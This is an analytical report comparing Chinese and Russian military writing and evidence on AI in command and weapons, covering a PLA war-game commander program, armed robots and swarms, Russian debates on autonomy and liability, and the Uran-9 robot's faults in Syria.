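The experiment is compatible with everything *PLA Daily* has written about human command, since no soldiers take orders from the program. But its developers are teaching software to command at the highest level of a campaign, a job the newspaper reserves for people. In 2024 Jia's team contrasted this with the American army, which used AI only as a commander's "virtual staff".

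Moving the program into a real headquarters would be difficult. A simulator can provide the locations of its own ships and the number still afloat, but real reports arrive late, contradict one another, and are sometimes false, particularly if officers are inflating them. The program's results in the war game are therefore poor evidence of how it would perform in war.

The program can still influence a real war even if it is used only in the laboratory. Suppose the staff are choosing between two landing plans. The virtual commander wins 140 of 200 runs with the first and 90 of 200 with the second, so a general picks the first. He has made the final decision, as the rule requires. But if the program is too biased toward quick attacks, or the simulated enemy responds to them too slowly, the figure of 140 is wrong and he has little way to tell. Jia's team built the program to test plans, so this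 risk is nearer than that of a machine giving orders.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute describes AI war-gaming as the PLA's substitute for the combat experience it lacks. NBR expects better simulation both to train inexperienced forces and to produce data for an eventual "command brain". That data would come from programs fighting each other under rules that Chinese engineers wrote, so a command brain trained on it would be very good at the simulation but not necessarily at real combat.

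### Who decides to fire

The virtual commander has no weapons. For armed systems, it is useful to know whether a person approves each strike, supervises the system or takes no part, but public evidence seldom shows this.

| What outsiders have seen | Human role in a strike |
|---|---|
| Robot "wolves" firing at a beach, late 2025 | Probably a human approves, since operators steer them remotely |
| A robot "wolf" scouting ahead of infantry, late 2025 | Cannot be identified |
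| First-person-view drones in the same drill | Probably a human chooses the target |
| Atlas drone swarm, March 2026 | Cannot be identified |
| Unmanned wingmen in pilot training, 2026 | Cannot be identified |
| GJ-21 drone flying from a ship, 2026 | Cannot be identified |
| Vehicles and aircraft in the September 2025 parade | Cannot be identified |
| Language models for headquarters | None of the published designs or requests described here has one firing a weapon |

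The robots are the best documented. DefenseMirror's *China Reveals Robot Wolves* (2025) reports that in July 2025 state media showed rifle-carrying "wolves", four-legged robots shaped roughly like large dogs, with two motorised infantry companies of the 76th Group Army. That autumn they appeared in a landing drill, apparently by a company of the 72nd Group Army, which would probably take part in an attack on Taiwan.

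FDD's *State Television Shows Chinese Military Using LiDAR-Equipped Robotic "Wolves"* (2025) analyses the footage. In one clip, operators steer the wolves by remote control across sand and obstacles while the machines fire to suppress the defenders. In another, a wolf walks ahead of a column of soldiers on a road, apparently navigating on its own using lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. It then gives covering fire.

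The second clip is easy to over-interpret. A robot may walk by itself while a soldier with a tablet controls its weapon, and television footage can't show which program is running or who is controlling the weapon. FDD's author also argues for restricting Chinese lidar in America, so has a reason to stress what the sensor does.

Army Recognition's *Chinese Military Tests Armed Robot Dogs and FPV Drones in Amphibious Drill* reports that in the drill's scenario, coastal fire stops the armoured vehicles, so the landing force sends in unmanned systems. Small quadcopters hit firing points, robot dogs loaded with explosives blow lanes through the obstacles, and others carry ammunition. A first-person-view drone normally has a pilot who watches through its camera and steers it into the target, although some models elsewhere can fly the last stretch on their own. The need for human control is harder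 to judge for the robot dogs, because one that carries a charge to a concrete barrier doesn't need a person to distinguish soldiers from civilians unless somebody is sheltering behind the barrier.

In August 2026, the PLA's news site, China Military Online, carried a video titled *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026), which shows army troops exercising with robot dogs and drones. The single sentence of text accompanying it doesn't mention who controls the machines' fire.

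### Swarms, wingmen and the parade

On 25 March 2026 Chinese state television broadcast the first complete demonstration of Atlas, a drone swarm system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) reports on an article about swarms by a research institute of CETC, a state-owned defence electronics group. The institute says that each drone controls itself and that the swarm's behaviour emerges from the drones' interaction. It also says that China is moving from isolated experiments to large-scale use.

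The command vehicle shows that people are connected to the swarm, but not whether they approve targets one at a time, watch with the power to stop an attack, or only start it. Approving each target separately would be slow with a large swarm. One of the purchasing requests that Probasco and colleagues found was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, at distances of over 200 miles. If one operator took ten seconds to check each target, approving 80 strikes would take more than 13 minutes. The PLA could use more operators, let one approval cover a group of targets, or drop the check. "Human control" would mean something different in each case, and no public source reveals which option the PLA has chosen.

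CETC's institute warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat. It wants people to judge a swarm on five capabilities, including survivability and decision-making.

Aircraft raise the same difficulty. International Business Times' *China Trains Fighter Pilots With AI Combat Drones* (2026) reports that Chinese fighter pilots now train with simulated unmanned wingmen. A pilot commanding such aircraft could approve each shot or only assign an area, and may have little attention for either in a dogfight. Trevithick's *Stealthy GJ-21 Drone Has Launched And Recovered From Type 076* (2026) covers China's claim that the stealthy GJ-21 drone has taken off from and landed on the country's new amphibious assault ship. Landing on a moving deck is a demanding test of flight control, but it does not show who would release a weapon.

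The parade of September 2025 is even weaker evidence, because observers can't tell from a drone on display whether its software is excellent, unreliable or missing. China displayed unmanned ground vehicles, underwater drones and jets meant to fly beside crewed aircraft. Narang (2025), an Indian brigadier, concluded that the PLA was applying a lesson from the war in Ukraine by pairing people with unmanned systems at sea, on land and in the air. That is a fair reading of what the PLA intends.

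### Language models at headquarters

Chinese engineers have published designs for language models that would help a headquarters. *Design of large language model application of data middle platform* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for command and control and includes some of its answers. When asked how many steps a commander usually takes to reach a decision, the model first lists analysing the enemy, judging the situation and drawing up a plan.

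An officer cadet could answer that from a textbook. A working staff would ask whether the 3rd Battalion can cross the river tonight, and the answer depends on the battalion's position, the state of its boats and the forecast current. A model that correctly lists the steps of a decision may still generate false information about these facts. The paper also took 16 months between submission and publication, so its model is old for this field.

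The PLA's purchasing requests include some for deploying models from DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company. Neither the requests nor the design in the journal shows that a headquarters uses one in its daily work. The best documented use in a unit is by armed police soldiers in Guangxi, who asked a phone app about their running.

### What the purchase notices add

*China's AI Arsenal*, a March 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, draws a broader argument from the purchasing requests. It argues that the PLA is buying many small, cheap projects with short deadlines and trying out what exists rather than waiting for breakthroughs. In their account, the PLA expects the gains to add up, and even failed projects should help it learn faster.

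Their most debated claim is that China's leaders do not trust the chain of command, and that the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems in place of a weak and inexperienced officer corps. They fear that commanders who rely too heavily on such systems will misread military and diplomatic signals. Some of the requested systems would draw on news and social media, which an adversary could flood with false reports.

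In the summary of their longer study, Probasco and colleagues say that the PLA sees these systems as a way to compensate for its officers' weaknesses, but in their conclusions they say only that the PLA "may be particularly interested" in them for this reason. The cautious version is better, because the requests for decision support quoted in the study describe data, forecasts and maps, which an army with superb officers would also want. The idea that software will make up for poor officers comes from other knowledge of the PLA, and Lim objects to it, pointing out that *PLA Daily* rejects it. Requests for software that checks officers' plans, or blocks those it rates as unsound, would be more direct evidence.

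The study is based on more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Most of the requests it discusses have small budgets, and many have deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were trial purchases. Such a deadline suits a prototype but leaves no time to try a recognition program in both summer and winter. Any serious testing would have to come later, and the requests don't show whether it did.

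Most of the targeting requests concern finding, locating and tracking objects, and a few concern assessing damage afterwards. None covers the decision to strike, which comes between these steps in the kill chain. This gap does not show that the PLA reserves the decision for people, because the collection contains no classified documents or major weapons, and the study leaves most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later work. Software that decides to fire would most likely be in that missing material.

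Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the requests alone whether anything was delivered or used. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers withhold references to individual documents, so a reader who wants to check a quotation has to ask them.

CSET, the Georgetown University centre where all three work, also studied 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts awarded in the same two years. An award is closer to evidence of use than a request is, because it shows that the PLA chose a supplier, but it doesn't show that any brigade uses the product. Dividing the awards by the requests would not give a reliable success rate, because the two collections may not describe the same projects.

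### Failures in exercises

Accounts of these exercises cover damage to machines in much more detail than software errors. Army Recognition considers legged robots slow, noisy, easy to spot by their heat and fragile under fire. It expects the landing scenario to work only if drones first silence the defenders' guns. These are an analyst's judgements of a filmed drill in which any failures were scripted.

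The Jerusalem Post reports that small-arms fire disabled one of the robots in a firing-range trial, and that engineers complained that exposed parts made the machines vulnerable. It does not say what the unit or the manufacturer changed afterwards. It also reports that the mixed force of soldiers and machines cut the time from detecting a target to destroying it to under ten seconds. If that is true, a person who approved the strike had only a few seconds to look. The article is weak evidence because it is second-hand and its writers used a news-analysis system.

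None of these accounts describes a program choosing the wrong target, a swarm losing its link or a commander rejecting a machine's advice. Such things very probably happen, as they do in any army that tries new equipment. China's 2025 rules on military information online give editors a good reason to leave them out. The units' own reports in Chinese may contain more than the foreign coverage.

When PLA articles do admit a problem, they tend to describe one unit's difficulty, usually with its personnel, and the local remedy it found, as in the reports collected in Exovera's *PLA Service Articles Published in June 2025* (2025). The articles don't report whether the PLA then changed its guidance for other units.

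Something similar may be happening with drones. According to The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026), individual brigades are testing their own drone defences, and analysts warn that the brigades are duplicating one another's work. Trying several methods at once is sensible if the brigades compare results. Otherwise, one brigade may spend months on a jammer that another has already found useless.

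## Russian military journals on AI decisions, failure and testing

Russian officers wrote about using computers in military command long before modern machine learning, and they still discuss AI largely in the terms they used then. Puranen and Kukkola call Vasily Burenok the leading Russian theorist of military AI. Burenok, a reserve major general, headed the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences in 2021. Before that, he ran the Defence Ministry's 46th institute, which studies what weapons Russia should develop and buy.

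In April 2021 Burenok published an article in *Military Thought* on AI in future military confrontation. Fink reviewed it for the NATO Defense College in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (2021) and translated long passages.

### Burenok's expectations of AI

Burenok complains that Russian journalists and military writers call almost anything with a simple command program "AI". He thinks this is harmful because true AI is immeasurably harder to build than the most complex control system, and people who confuse the two may never build true AI.

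He defines AI as a computer that can make decisions under great uncertainty, from mixed and incomplete information, while the situation keeps changing. It must also learn, and rewrite its own software for situations its programmers did not foresee.

He expects such systems to change economic, information and cyber conflict as well as armed combat. The uses he lists include predicting accidents at military sites, propaganda, logistics and weapon design. In his view, priorities worldwide include identifying targets from several kinds of sensor, controlling mixed groups of robots and crewed vehicles, and working out which target to destroy first. He thought each system would have a narrow task, because one that could do everything a person does would cost too much and be less efficient. But developers have since built general-purpose models that can each write code, summarise reports and analyse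 images.

Burenok considers software for a weapon easier to develop than software for commanding troops. A missile's program may only have to follow one ship, while a division commander may have to decide whether to reinforce a bridgehead when half his battalions have stopped reporting. Burenok argues that situations in battle do not repeat, so nobody can write an algorithm for every case. So far, automation can only prepare information for the commander's decision.

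This argument leaves the decision with the human because of a technical limit, which an AI that met Burenok's own definition would overcome. But he closes by warning that letting any system, "even the most perfect", plan its own behaviour and change its own algorithms is a very risky path whose consequences nobody fully understands. He wants machines to learn but fears letting them change themselves, and Fink's account contains no rule for how much learning is too much.

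Burenok also names five problems that developers have yet to solve. They have to put political, military and psychological knowledge into a form a computer can use, model human reasoning in combat, and let people talk to the system in ordinary language, including when they shout informal orders in mortal danger. They also need planning algorithms that can use many sources at once, and ways for a system to keep learning while it works. Since 2021, language models have made it much easier to talk to a computer in ordinary language. Burenok does not list testing as a separate problem.

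### What changes when a command system learns

Burenok is arguing with the Soviet tradition of the automated command system, or ASU. Puranen and Kukkola describe an ASU as a cybernetic system that helps people plan and manage a process, not just a set of computers. The most developed ASUs are expert systems, which apply rules that specialists have written in advance rather than learning.

An air-defence ASU might have a rule that assigns any unidentified aircraft closer than 40 kilometres to the nearest battery that still has missiles. A tester can read the rule, enter one aircraft at 39 kilometres and another at 41, and see whether the program treats each correctly. The same inputs will give the same results next year, and if the rule turns out to be bad, an engineer can find it and change it. Such a system is weak in cases nobody wrote a rule for, such as a damaged friendly aircraft returning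 with its identification equipment dead.

A program that has learned from thousands of past flights might recognise the damaged aircraft by the way it flies. But testers can only sample the program's behaviour, and their results soon go out of date if it keeps learning in service. For example, it could learn from enemy decoys for six months after a commission approves it.

Burenok and other Russian authors treat this continued self-modification as inherent to AI. Many practical systems don't change during use, because engineers train the software and then freeze it until the next update. A frozen program is still hard to inspect, but the version in the field is the same one that passed the trial.

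Russia has meanwhile worked extensively on the older kind of system. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, the digitalisation of command began with many detailed standards for terminology, system architecture, hardware and software integration, and information management. The armed forces also moved to Astra Linux, a Russian-controlled operating system. They now have a common base to which they could add AI, but CSIS finds that they still face deeper institutional and methodological obstacles to connecting the whole command system.

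### Burenok's eight problems

Later in 2021, Burenok returned to the dangers of military AI in a talk at the Army-2021 forum, which he then published in his academy's journal. *Problems of Using Artificial Intelligence Systems in Military Affairs* (Burenok, 2021) lists eight problems and supports a call for an international agreement and domestic rules on how developers create, test and field military AI. Burenok wants the rules to require technical mechanisms that guarantee a solution to each problem, but he proposes no such mechanism or passing score.

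Three of the problems are legal. An AI system has to comply with the laws of war, someone has to answer for its crimes, and states have to stop "bad parents", such as terrorist groups or the governments of rogue states, from developing AI that violates those laws. Burenok discusses responsibility by recalling the Nuremberg trials, where the victors could find and punish the people who had given criminal orders. Some specialists would hold the commander responsible for an AI's decision. Burenok doubts this is right, because the commander cannot control the system, especially if it has "strong" AI, which is close to human intelligence.

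Writers in *PLA Daily* share this concern but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the commander should stay in charge because only a person can bear responsibility. Burenok objects that it is unfair to hold commanders responsible for what they don't control, and he says the problem has no obvious solution yet.

The technical problems are hacking, "psychological stability", unrestrained self-improvement and humane behaviour. He reports that some specialists expect strong AI to defend itself against hacking, but replies that there is no convincing evidence for this because strong AI does not exist. His concern about psychological stability is that a machine close to the human mind might go mad under jamming, electromagnetic radiation or the impact of explosions and shrapnel. This idea is speculative, but weapons ordinarily face such conditions. Engineers can jam a drone's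 sensors, shake its computer and count the wrong decisions without first settling whether software can go mad.

Humane behaviour includes sparing medical staff, the wounded, the shipwrecked and soldiers who surrender. Burenok asks what signs a system would use to tell combatants from non-combatants in the same place, but does not answer the question.

His evidence that current systems fail this test is weak. He cites Pakistani figures of at least 67 civilians killed in 317 American drone strikes, and a campaign group's ratio of 28 civilians killed for every terrorist. People flew those drones and approved the strikes, so even if the figures are accurate, they reflect human decisions and human intelligence reports.

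Burenok also dismisses American ethical principles for military AI as a declaration of good intentions with no means of carrying them out. He lists four: responsibility, impartiality, openness to analysis and controllability. The US Defense Department adopted five in February 2020. His list omits reliability, which calls for testing throughout a system's life, even though he asks for rules on testing in the same article. He took the list from a Russian news site, so the omission may not be his own.

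For the eighth problem, Burenok asks why a soldier would improve his own knowledge and skills if AI does most of the work. This matters for human control because an officer who has never planned a river crossing will have trouble seeing what is wrong with a machine's plan for one.

### Who would let a machine decide

The issue of *Military Thought* with Burenok's article also carried one by Galkin and Stepanov on the security of AI in military systems. Puranen and Kukkola cite that article and a 2023 article by Durnev and two co-authors for the view that autonomous combat robots will take 10 to 15 years to develop, which means between 2031 and 2038, counting from the articles' publication. The authors usually reject the idea of humanoid "terminators".

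Other Russian theorists want full autonomy once it is possible. They expect robots on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and they expect the most advanced ones to choose their own targets, act on those choices and fight in swarms. They argue that robots reduce casualties and can replace costly platforms and scarce specialists. They also predict that these robots will resist manipulation, but this is a requirement, and an engineer would have to show that a particular robot meets it.

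Lieutenant General Sergeantov and his two co-authors accept a large role for AI without saying what role humans should have. Their June 2022 article in *Military Thought* is available in English in CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022). They expect AI-based systems to ensure that decisions are accurate and keep pace with fast operations, and call this the reality of tomorrow. Just before this, they warn that effective weapons and rapid change make command errors more damaging and sometimes leave no time to correct them. They conclude that commanders need intelligence earlier. The same reasoning applies to errors by the AI, which they don't discuss.

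Glukhov, a colonel of justice whose article appeared in *Military Thought* that August, is much more specific. He found nothing in international or Russian law that requires a person to take part when a robot kills. Russian law has general rules on weapons and on liability for harm, but none written for AI. He argues that nobody can be liable for breaking rules that do not exist, because the constitution forbids punishing an act that was not an offence at the time. This seems too broad, because the ban on attacking civilians applies whatever weapon a soldier uses. His argument fits lesser failures better, such as sending out a robot after a software change that nobody checked.

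Glukhov says autonomous killing has begun, and cites as proof the Turkish Kargu-2 drones that attacked fighters in Libya in 2020 and the computer-controlled machine gun that killed the Iranian nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh that November. He presents both as settled facts. A person can still operate a computer-controlled gun remotely, so the second example in particular needs more evidence than he gives.

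He wants lawmakers to list the situations in which a person has to make the important decisions, and the weapons that may never have AI because only a human may fire them. He would let AI act without waiting for approval in some defensive cases, such as when a missile or drone is approaching a command centre. He leaves to the future rules whether AI may do so in an attack or with cyber weapons.

Yuan and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Military Science also thought machine decisions were most suitable in air and missile defence. Glukhov's exception has the same problem as theirs if the approaching object might be a civilian aircraft.

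Glukhov's most useful proposal is for rules on when an operator may reject the AI's recommendation without legal consequences. He does not want the operator to press whatever button the AI recommends, like Pavlov's dog with a weapon. Without such rules, an officer who rejects a correct warning and loses a radar may face an investigation, while one who accepts a false warning can blame the software. Agreeing is therefore safer for the officer, even when he has doubts. None of the *PLA Daily* articles described earlier proposes this protection for commanders.

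Glukhov also wants AI to stop an attack when it detects a white flag, raised hands, a wounded soldier or a non-combatant. He develops the problem of responsibility that Burenok raised. He argues that a developer cannot answer for a program that has rewritten itself, and that an operator cannot fully control a system whose rules he doesn't know. He proposes dividing legal liability among the state, the military command and the manufacturer, and perhaps changing the rules on compulsory insurance. Insurance would compensate victims but do little to make the system more accurate.

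Civilian academics tend to be firmer about keeping a person involved. In *Implementation of Autonomous Digital Platforms in the Military Sphere*, Kovalev (2025), of Russia's presidential academy of public administration, concludes that the human role must not be nominal, and that an operator should be able to interpret an AI's decisions and have the authority to correct them. Kovalev observes that the operator of an Israeli Harop attack drone may only set its initial parameters, since the interface and technical delays limit any later intervention. *Militarization of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a 2024 article from RUDN University in Moscow, treats the removal of humans from decisions as the main threat in the move from robots to intelligent weapons because of AI's opacity, the "black-box" problem that Chinese writers also raise.

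Russian authors who want a human to make the decision mostly cite responsibility, opacity and the unpredictability of software that changes itself, while those who accept autonomy cite speed, casualties and cost. Glukhov accepts both sets of reasons, so he needs a list of exceptions.

### What the reliability engineers require

Engineers in Penza, a city southeast of Moscow, have examined in more depth how AI fails, writing in the technical journal *Reliability and Quality of Complex Systems*. *The Artificial Intelligence Risks When Used in Sociotechnical Systems* (2025), by Mikheev, Prokofiev and Semochkina of Penza State Technological University, a civilian institution, covers the people and organisations around an autonomous device as well as the device itself.

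They review published surveys and accident research, and use Uber's self-driving test cars as their main case to illustrate five sources of risk. The technological faults included trouble recognising objects and predicting where a pedestrian would walk, a rule that delayed the car's reaction to a suspected danger, and limits on emergency braking. The structural risk was that a failure in one part of the system spread to others. The organisational risk was weak supervision. The company also had gaps in its knowledge of road situations, an "epistemological" risk, meaning that people did not know how the car could fail. The cultural risk was that the company emphasised performance figures, ignored operating staff and overestimated human vigilance.

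The last point matters for weapons with a human on the loop. Uber had a person in the car to watch the software, and that person was part of the system that failed. A soldier watching a drone that has flown correctly for 200 hours is in much the same position, but may also be under fire.

For critical devices, whose failure can cost lives, Mikheev and colleagues set out five criteria:

- *Reliability and predictability.* Developers set standards during design, and the device has to meet them before anyone declares it ready. Once it is in service, its users keep collecting data and periodically check that it still meets them.
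- *Intervention.* An operator can redirect or stop the system in time, as far as the mission allows.
- *Information.* The operator knows what the system is for and can find out, in an acceptable time, why it took a critical decision. There are clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
- *Limits on tasks.* The designers restrict the number and kind of tasks, with extra controls for dangerous ones.
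- *Limits on geography.* The operator sets boundaries. A device that crosses them can abandon its task and return to its starting point.

The first criterion addresses software that changes in service, because it requires new checks after the device has passed its trials. But the paper doesn't say how many errors are acceptable or how often to check for them. The second criterion's condition could cancel the rule when it matters most, since a mission through heavy jamming may not allow any intervention.

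Geographical limits are the easiest to test. An engineer can set a boundary, send the drone across it and see whether it turns back. The engineer should then repeat the trial with satellite navigation jammed, because a drone that has lost its position cannot detect that it has crossed the boundary.

The three engineers take this scheme from a RAND study of autonomous weapons. Human control begins with legal rules set before anybody develops the system. People then exercise it through design and development, the rules for using the weapon and the choice of objectives, and afterwards they analyse battle damage and other events. Different people are in control at different stages of the life cycle. This is a sensible way to reduce errors, but, like the Chinese division of decisions by level, it allows strikes that no person approved.

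*Genesis of Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Their Implementation in Autonomous Systems* (Prokofiev, 2025), published in the same issue, traces seven paths from autonomous weapons to disaster. In one, a drone swarm wrongly classifies small movements of an enemy swarm as possibly hostile and takes a slightly more defensive formation. The enemy swarm classifies this change as hostile, and the two escalate although neither has malfunctioned in the usual sense. Testing either swarm alone would not reveal the fault.

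Prokofiev calls automation bias one of the most insidious of the "boring" risks. More accurate software may even make it worse, because users who trust a program notice fewer of its failures. Suppose a program gives 100 false alarms a year and its operators catch 90 of them, so 10 get through. If an improved version gives only 30 but the operators, now more trusting, catch 10, then 20 get through, twice as many as before.

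Prokofiev recommends more work on verification (proving that a system meets its specification) and on wargames that measure how speed and autonomy affect decisions. Verification does not catch errors in the specification itself. If the specification defines a tank as a large tracked vehicle with a long arm at the front, a verified program may attack an excavator.

### Surveys instead of trials

The engineers present no Russian field data in these papers. Prokofiev says research in this area is not yet based on much experience of deploying such systems. Many developments are secret, so he relies on expert opinion, most of it Western.

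He doesn't always handle it carefully. He attributes his survey figures to 29 military AI specialists whom RAND questioned, but one of his charts shows 0.76 per cent of respondents giving no answer. One person out of 29 is 3.4 per cent, so the figure must come from a much larger group. In his article with Mikheev and Semochkina, he gives the same RAND study 2,500 respondents, which fits the 0.76 per cent far better.

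In Prokofiev's other chart, 31 per cent of respondents agree that autonomous weapons make more mistakes than people and 40 per cent disagree. The respondents gave opinions and were not asked to measure error rates, so even a correct count of their answers would not show how reliable the weapons are.

A third Penza paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Issues of Reliability and Quality of Robotics of Complex Military Systems* (Godunov, Shishkov and colleagues, 2025), has five authors, two of them from the local branch of the Military Academy of Logistics. The five say they used open reports on surveys of developers and users, and they promise an assessment of reliability in combat, but the article contains no survey results, failure rates or trial records.

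Much of the paper is about using AI to make other equipment reliable. For example, software can analyze how a vehicle has been running and predict when it will need repair, which saves time and spare parts. The authors define the reliability of the software itself as the ability to work stably and predictably in varied uses. They warn that wrong decisions can hurt people, and they call for well-founded testing and verification suited to the particular combat scenario, but they do not describe a test.

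Godunov and colleagues also rank AI on a scale from zero, for a calculator, to five, for a system that can solve problems humans can't. Because the scale measures ability, a program could rank high on it for its best answers and still be too erratic to aim a gun.

Godunov and colleagues write that a system becomes more reliable if it can correct its own algorithms as new data arrive, which Burenok saw as a danger. Either may be right in a given case, depending on the data. Only a new trial would show whether the software had improved, and Godunov and colleagues, unlike Mikheev and colleagues, do not require one. They also list taking people out of the control of weapons altogether among the uses of AI, and they give reduced human error as a benefit. They come closer to accepting full autonomy than any of the other engineers.

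### The war in Ukraine as evidence

*Military Thought* sometimes publishes blunt criticism of equipment that does not work. In July 2022 it published an article, also translated by CNA, in which Lieutenant General Yeryomin and Colonel Chorny drew on the war in Ukraine and earlier conflicts to argue that existing measures against small drones were ineffective. They wrote that Russian radars did not reliably detect small, slow, low-flying aircraft. Anti-aircraft shells were unlikely to hit them, the fuses of guided missiles might not go off, and jamming equipment fell short in frequency range, power and reaction time.

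They also show that some units were far from using any kind of AI. For example, they propose that observers from other branches report drones to the air-defence command post, where somebody could enter the coordinates by hand. They want algorithms for analysing reconnaissance data and directing fire, but the automated systems of different branches do not yet exchange information.

This frankness is about radars, guns and jammers, but the Russian AI articles discussed here contain nothing as frank about software. One reason may be that little military AI was in use in 2022. It may also be easier to admit that an old radar cannot detect a new kind of target than to report that a favoured new program picks the wrong target.

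The 2025 papers make little use of the war as evidence. Godunov and colleagues name two ground robots that Russian forces use in Ukraine. One operator controls the Depesha, which carries food, ammunition and fuel to the front and brings back the wounded. The tracked Karakal carries 500 kilograms and has a range of 150 kilometres, and an operator can control it from up to two kilometres away. The authors do not say how often the robots break down, lose their link or fail to arrive. The examples also provide little evidence about AI decisions, since a person drives both machines.

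*Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security* (Zatsarinny and Ivanov, 2025) reviews the problems of bringing AI into the armed forces, with an emphasis on American policy. It appeared in the journal of Burenok's academy. Burenok had also taken his examples from American programmes four years earlier.

Better evidence may exist outside the journals. CSIS reports that in 2025 the Russian military began systematically collecting data on unmanned operations and the results of strikes to develop AI software for tactical use. The Penza engineers lacked such data. It would still need checking, because an attack drone's camera is destroyed when the drone explodes, so its last picture shows the target before impact. Unless a second drone films the result, a near miss or a hit on a decoy can be recorded as a success.

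### How Puranen and Kukkola compare the two debates

For their December 2025 article, Puranen and Kukkola searched a database of Russian military periodicals from January 2014 to October 2024 and added foreign-policy journals, official strategies, speeches and news reports. For China, they used books, academic articles, and commentary from magazines and *PLA Daily*, all from the same period. They marked the references to AI, grouped them by theme, and condensed the themes into "core assumptions" that each country's authors share. They found seven in the Russian texts. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of their account that focuses on reliability.

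| Russian core assumption | What the authors expect | Bearing on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| AI in command | Faster and more precise awareness, planning and fire | They assume that AI copes with incomplete information |
| Robots in war | Robots everywhere, the best of them fully autonomous | Ethical risks, long development, resistance to manipulation |
| Asymmetry | A cheap answer to costly Western forces | None |
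| Information superiority | An advantage that decides wars, partly in peacetime | Little, since the aim is mostly to mislead the enemy |
| A revolution in military power | Much more effective weapons | They assume that the weapons work |
| Strategic stability | New threats to nuclear deterrence | More about enemy capabilities than software errors |
| Technological sovereignty | Russia needs its own AI to remain a great power | Dependence on foreigners, not error |

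Of the seven assumptions, only the one about robots comes with an explicit warning about using AI in combat, and the two scholars give that warning about two sentences. They say so little about the risks partly because they were studying how AI changes ideas of war, and partly because they were looking for shared views, which tends to leave out doubts that only a few writers raise. Their bibliography includes Galkin and Stepanov's article on security and an article by Durnev and colleagues on assessing the risks of AI, so Russian writing on failure is not as thin as the seven assumptions suggest. The scholars do not count how many articles support each assumption, so readers cannot tell from the study how common the doubts were.

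The comparison is more informative about how much each country's authors expect of AI. Chinese authors expect commanders and AI to form a "hybrid intelligence" and armies to reorganise around machines. Russian authors mostly give AI a supporting role in command, do not usually endorse merging human and machine, and hardly discuss how AI would change military organisation. Puranen and Kukkola think the long history of automated command systems may help explain why Russians link AI so closely to procurement and planning. They also find that Russians see AI more as a threat and the Chinese more as an opportunity.

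Some Russian authors treat AI as a coefficient in the "correlation of forces", the calculation planners use to compare two armies. Some expect AI to make weapons five to fifteen times as effective, so that 100 weapons would count as 500 to 1,500. A planner who uses such a figure assumes that the software will work in the weather and against the enemy on the day of battle.

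## The Uran-9 combat robot in Syria

The Penza engineers used no Russian trial results when they wrote about reliability, although some had been public since 2018. Those results were for the Uran-9, a small uncrewed tank that Russia tested in the Syrian civil war. In April 2018 a researcher from a Defence Ministry institute told a conference that the robot could not do its job. A few weeks later the ministry praised the robot's performance, and by January 2019 the army had adopted it.

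### What the robot was for

The Uran-9 weighs 12 tonnes and carries a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun, anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled flamethrowers. Its manufacturer unveiled it at an arms forum in September 2016 as a vehicle for reconnaissance and fire support, particularly in towns. Attackers lose many soldiers when they take buildings one by one, and using the robot would reduce that risk. One set consists of four robots and a truck-mounted command post, according to MilitaryLeak's *Russian Armed Forces to Receive 20 Uran-9 Unmanned Combat Ground Vehicle* (2021).

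An operator drives the Uran-9 and fires its weapons by radio. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, writes that the operator was meant to be up to three kilometres away, or up to six for a team of robots. According to some descriptions, the robot also has a little autonomy, such as driving itself along a preset route. But Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, reports that only a human could decide to open fire, citing two Russian specialists who wrote about the Uran-9 and similar robots in 2019. In the terms used earlier, a human was in the loop.

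At first, outsiders had only Russian statements as evidence that the trial had happened. Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robots at CNA, told Defense News in May 2018 that he had come across one supposed picture of a Uran-9 in Syria, which showed an old T-55 tank. Photographs and footage appeared in late 2019, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Russia deploys its Uran-9 combat robots in Syria* (2019). Sources disagree on whether the robot arrived in 2017 or 2018, but the trial had produced results by early April 2018.

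### The faults reported in April 2018

Andrei Anisimov, a senior research officer at the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute, presented the results at a conference at the naval academy in St Petersburg from 3 to 6 April. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia's unmanned mini-tank* reports most of the figures, and Bendett gives the fullest English account of Anisimov's conclusions. The longest list of faults appears in an unsigned translation on the blog btvtinfo (2019), which does not name the institute but gives figures that match those in the other two accounts.

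| What failed | Result in Syria | Fullest account |
|---|---|---|
| Control range | 300–500 metres on average, among low-rise buildings | Bendett |
| Radio link | 17 losses of control of up to one minute, two of up to an hour and a half | Bendett |
| Detecting and identifying targets | No further than 2 kilometres | Defence Blog |
| Thermal sight | Two failures | btvtinfo |
| 30 mm cannon | Six delays and one complete failure | Defence Blog |
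| Missile launch circuits | Eight faults | btvtinfo |
| Running gear | Unreliable rollers and suspension springs, no count given | Defence Blog |

In a town, the robot had only a tenth to a sixth of its intended control range. An operator who has to stay within 500 metres of a street battle is in range of rifles and mortars, so the robot doesn't protect him very well.

The link failures lasted at most three hours and 17 minutes in total, nearly all of it in the two long breaks. None of the accounts gives the number of robots, missions or hours of operation, so the failure rate can't be calculated. Three hours without a link would be far more serious in a ten-hour trial than in a 500-hour one. Similarly, the gun's six delays are hard to judge without the number of bursts it fired. The long breaks are serious however long the trial lasted, because an armoured vehicle that stands in a street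 for an hour and a half without responding is an easy target.

Thomas lists a claimed engagement range for the Uran-9 of five kilometres by day and three at night, but in Syria the operator could not identify targets more than two kilometres away. The sights and weapons were not stabilised, so the robot had to stop to fire. Operators aimed with low-resolution monochrome screens. One optical device, meant to find enemy sights and observation equipment, failed to detect them and produced many false signals.

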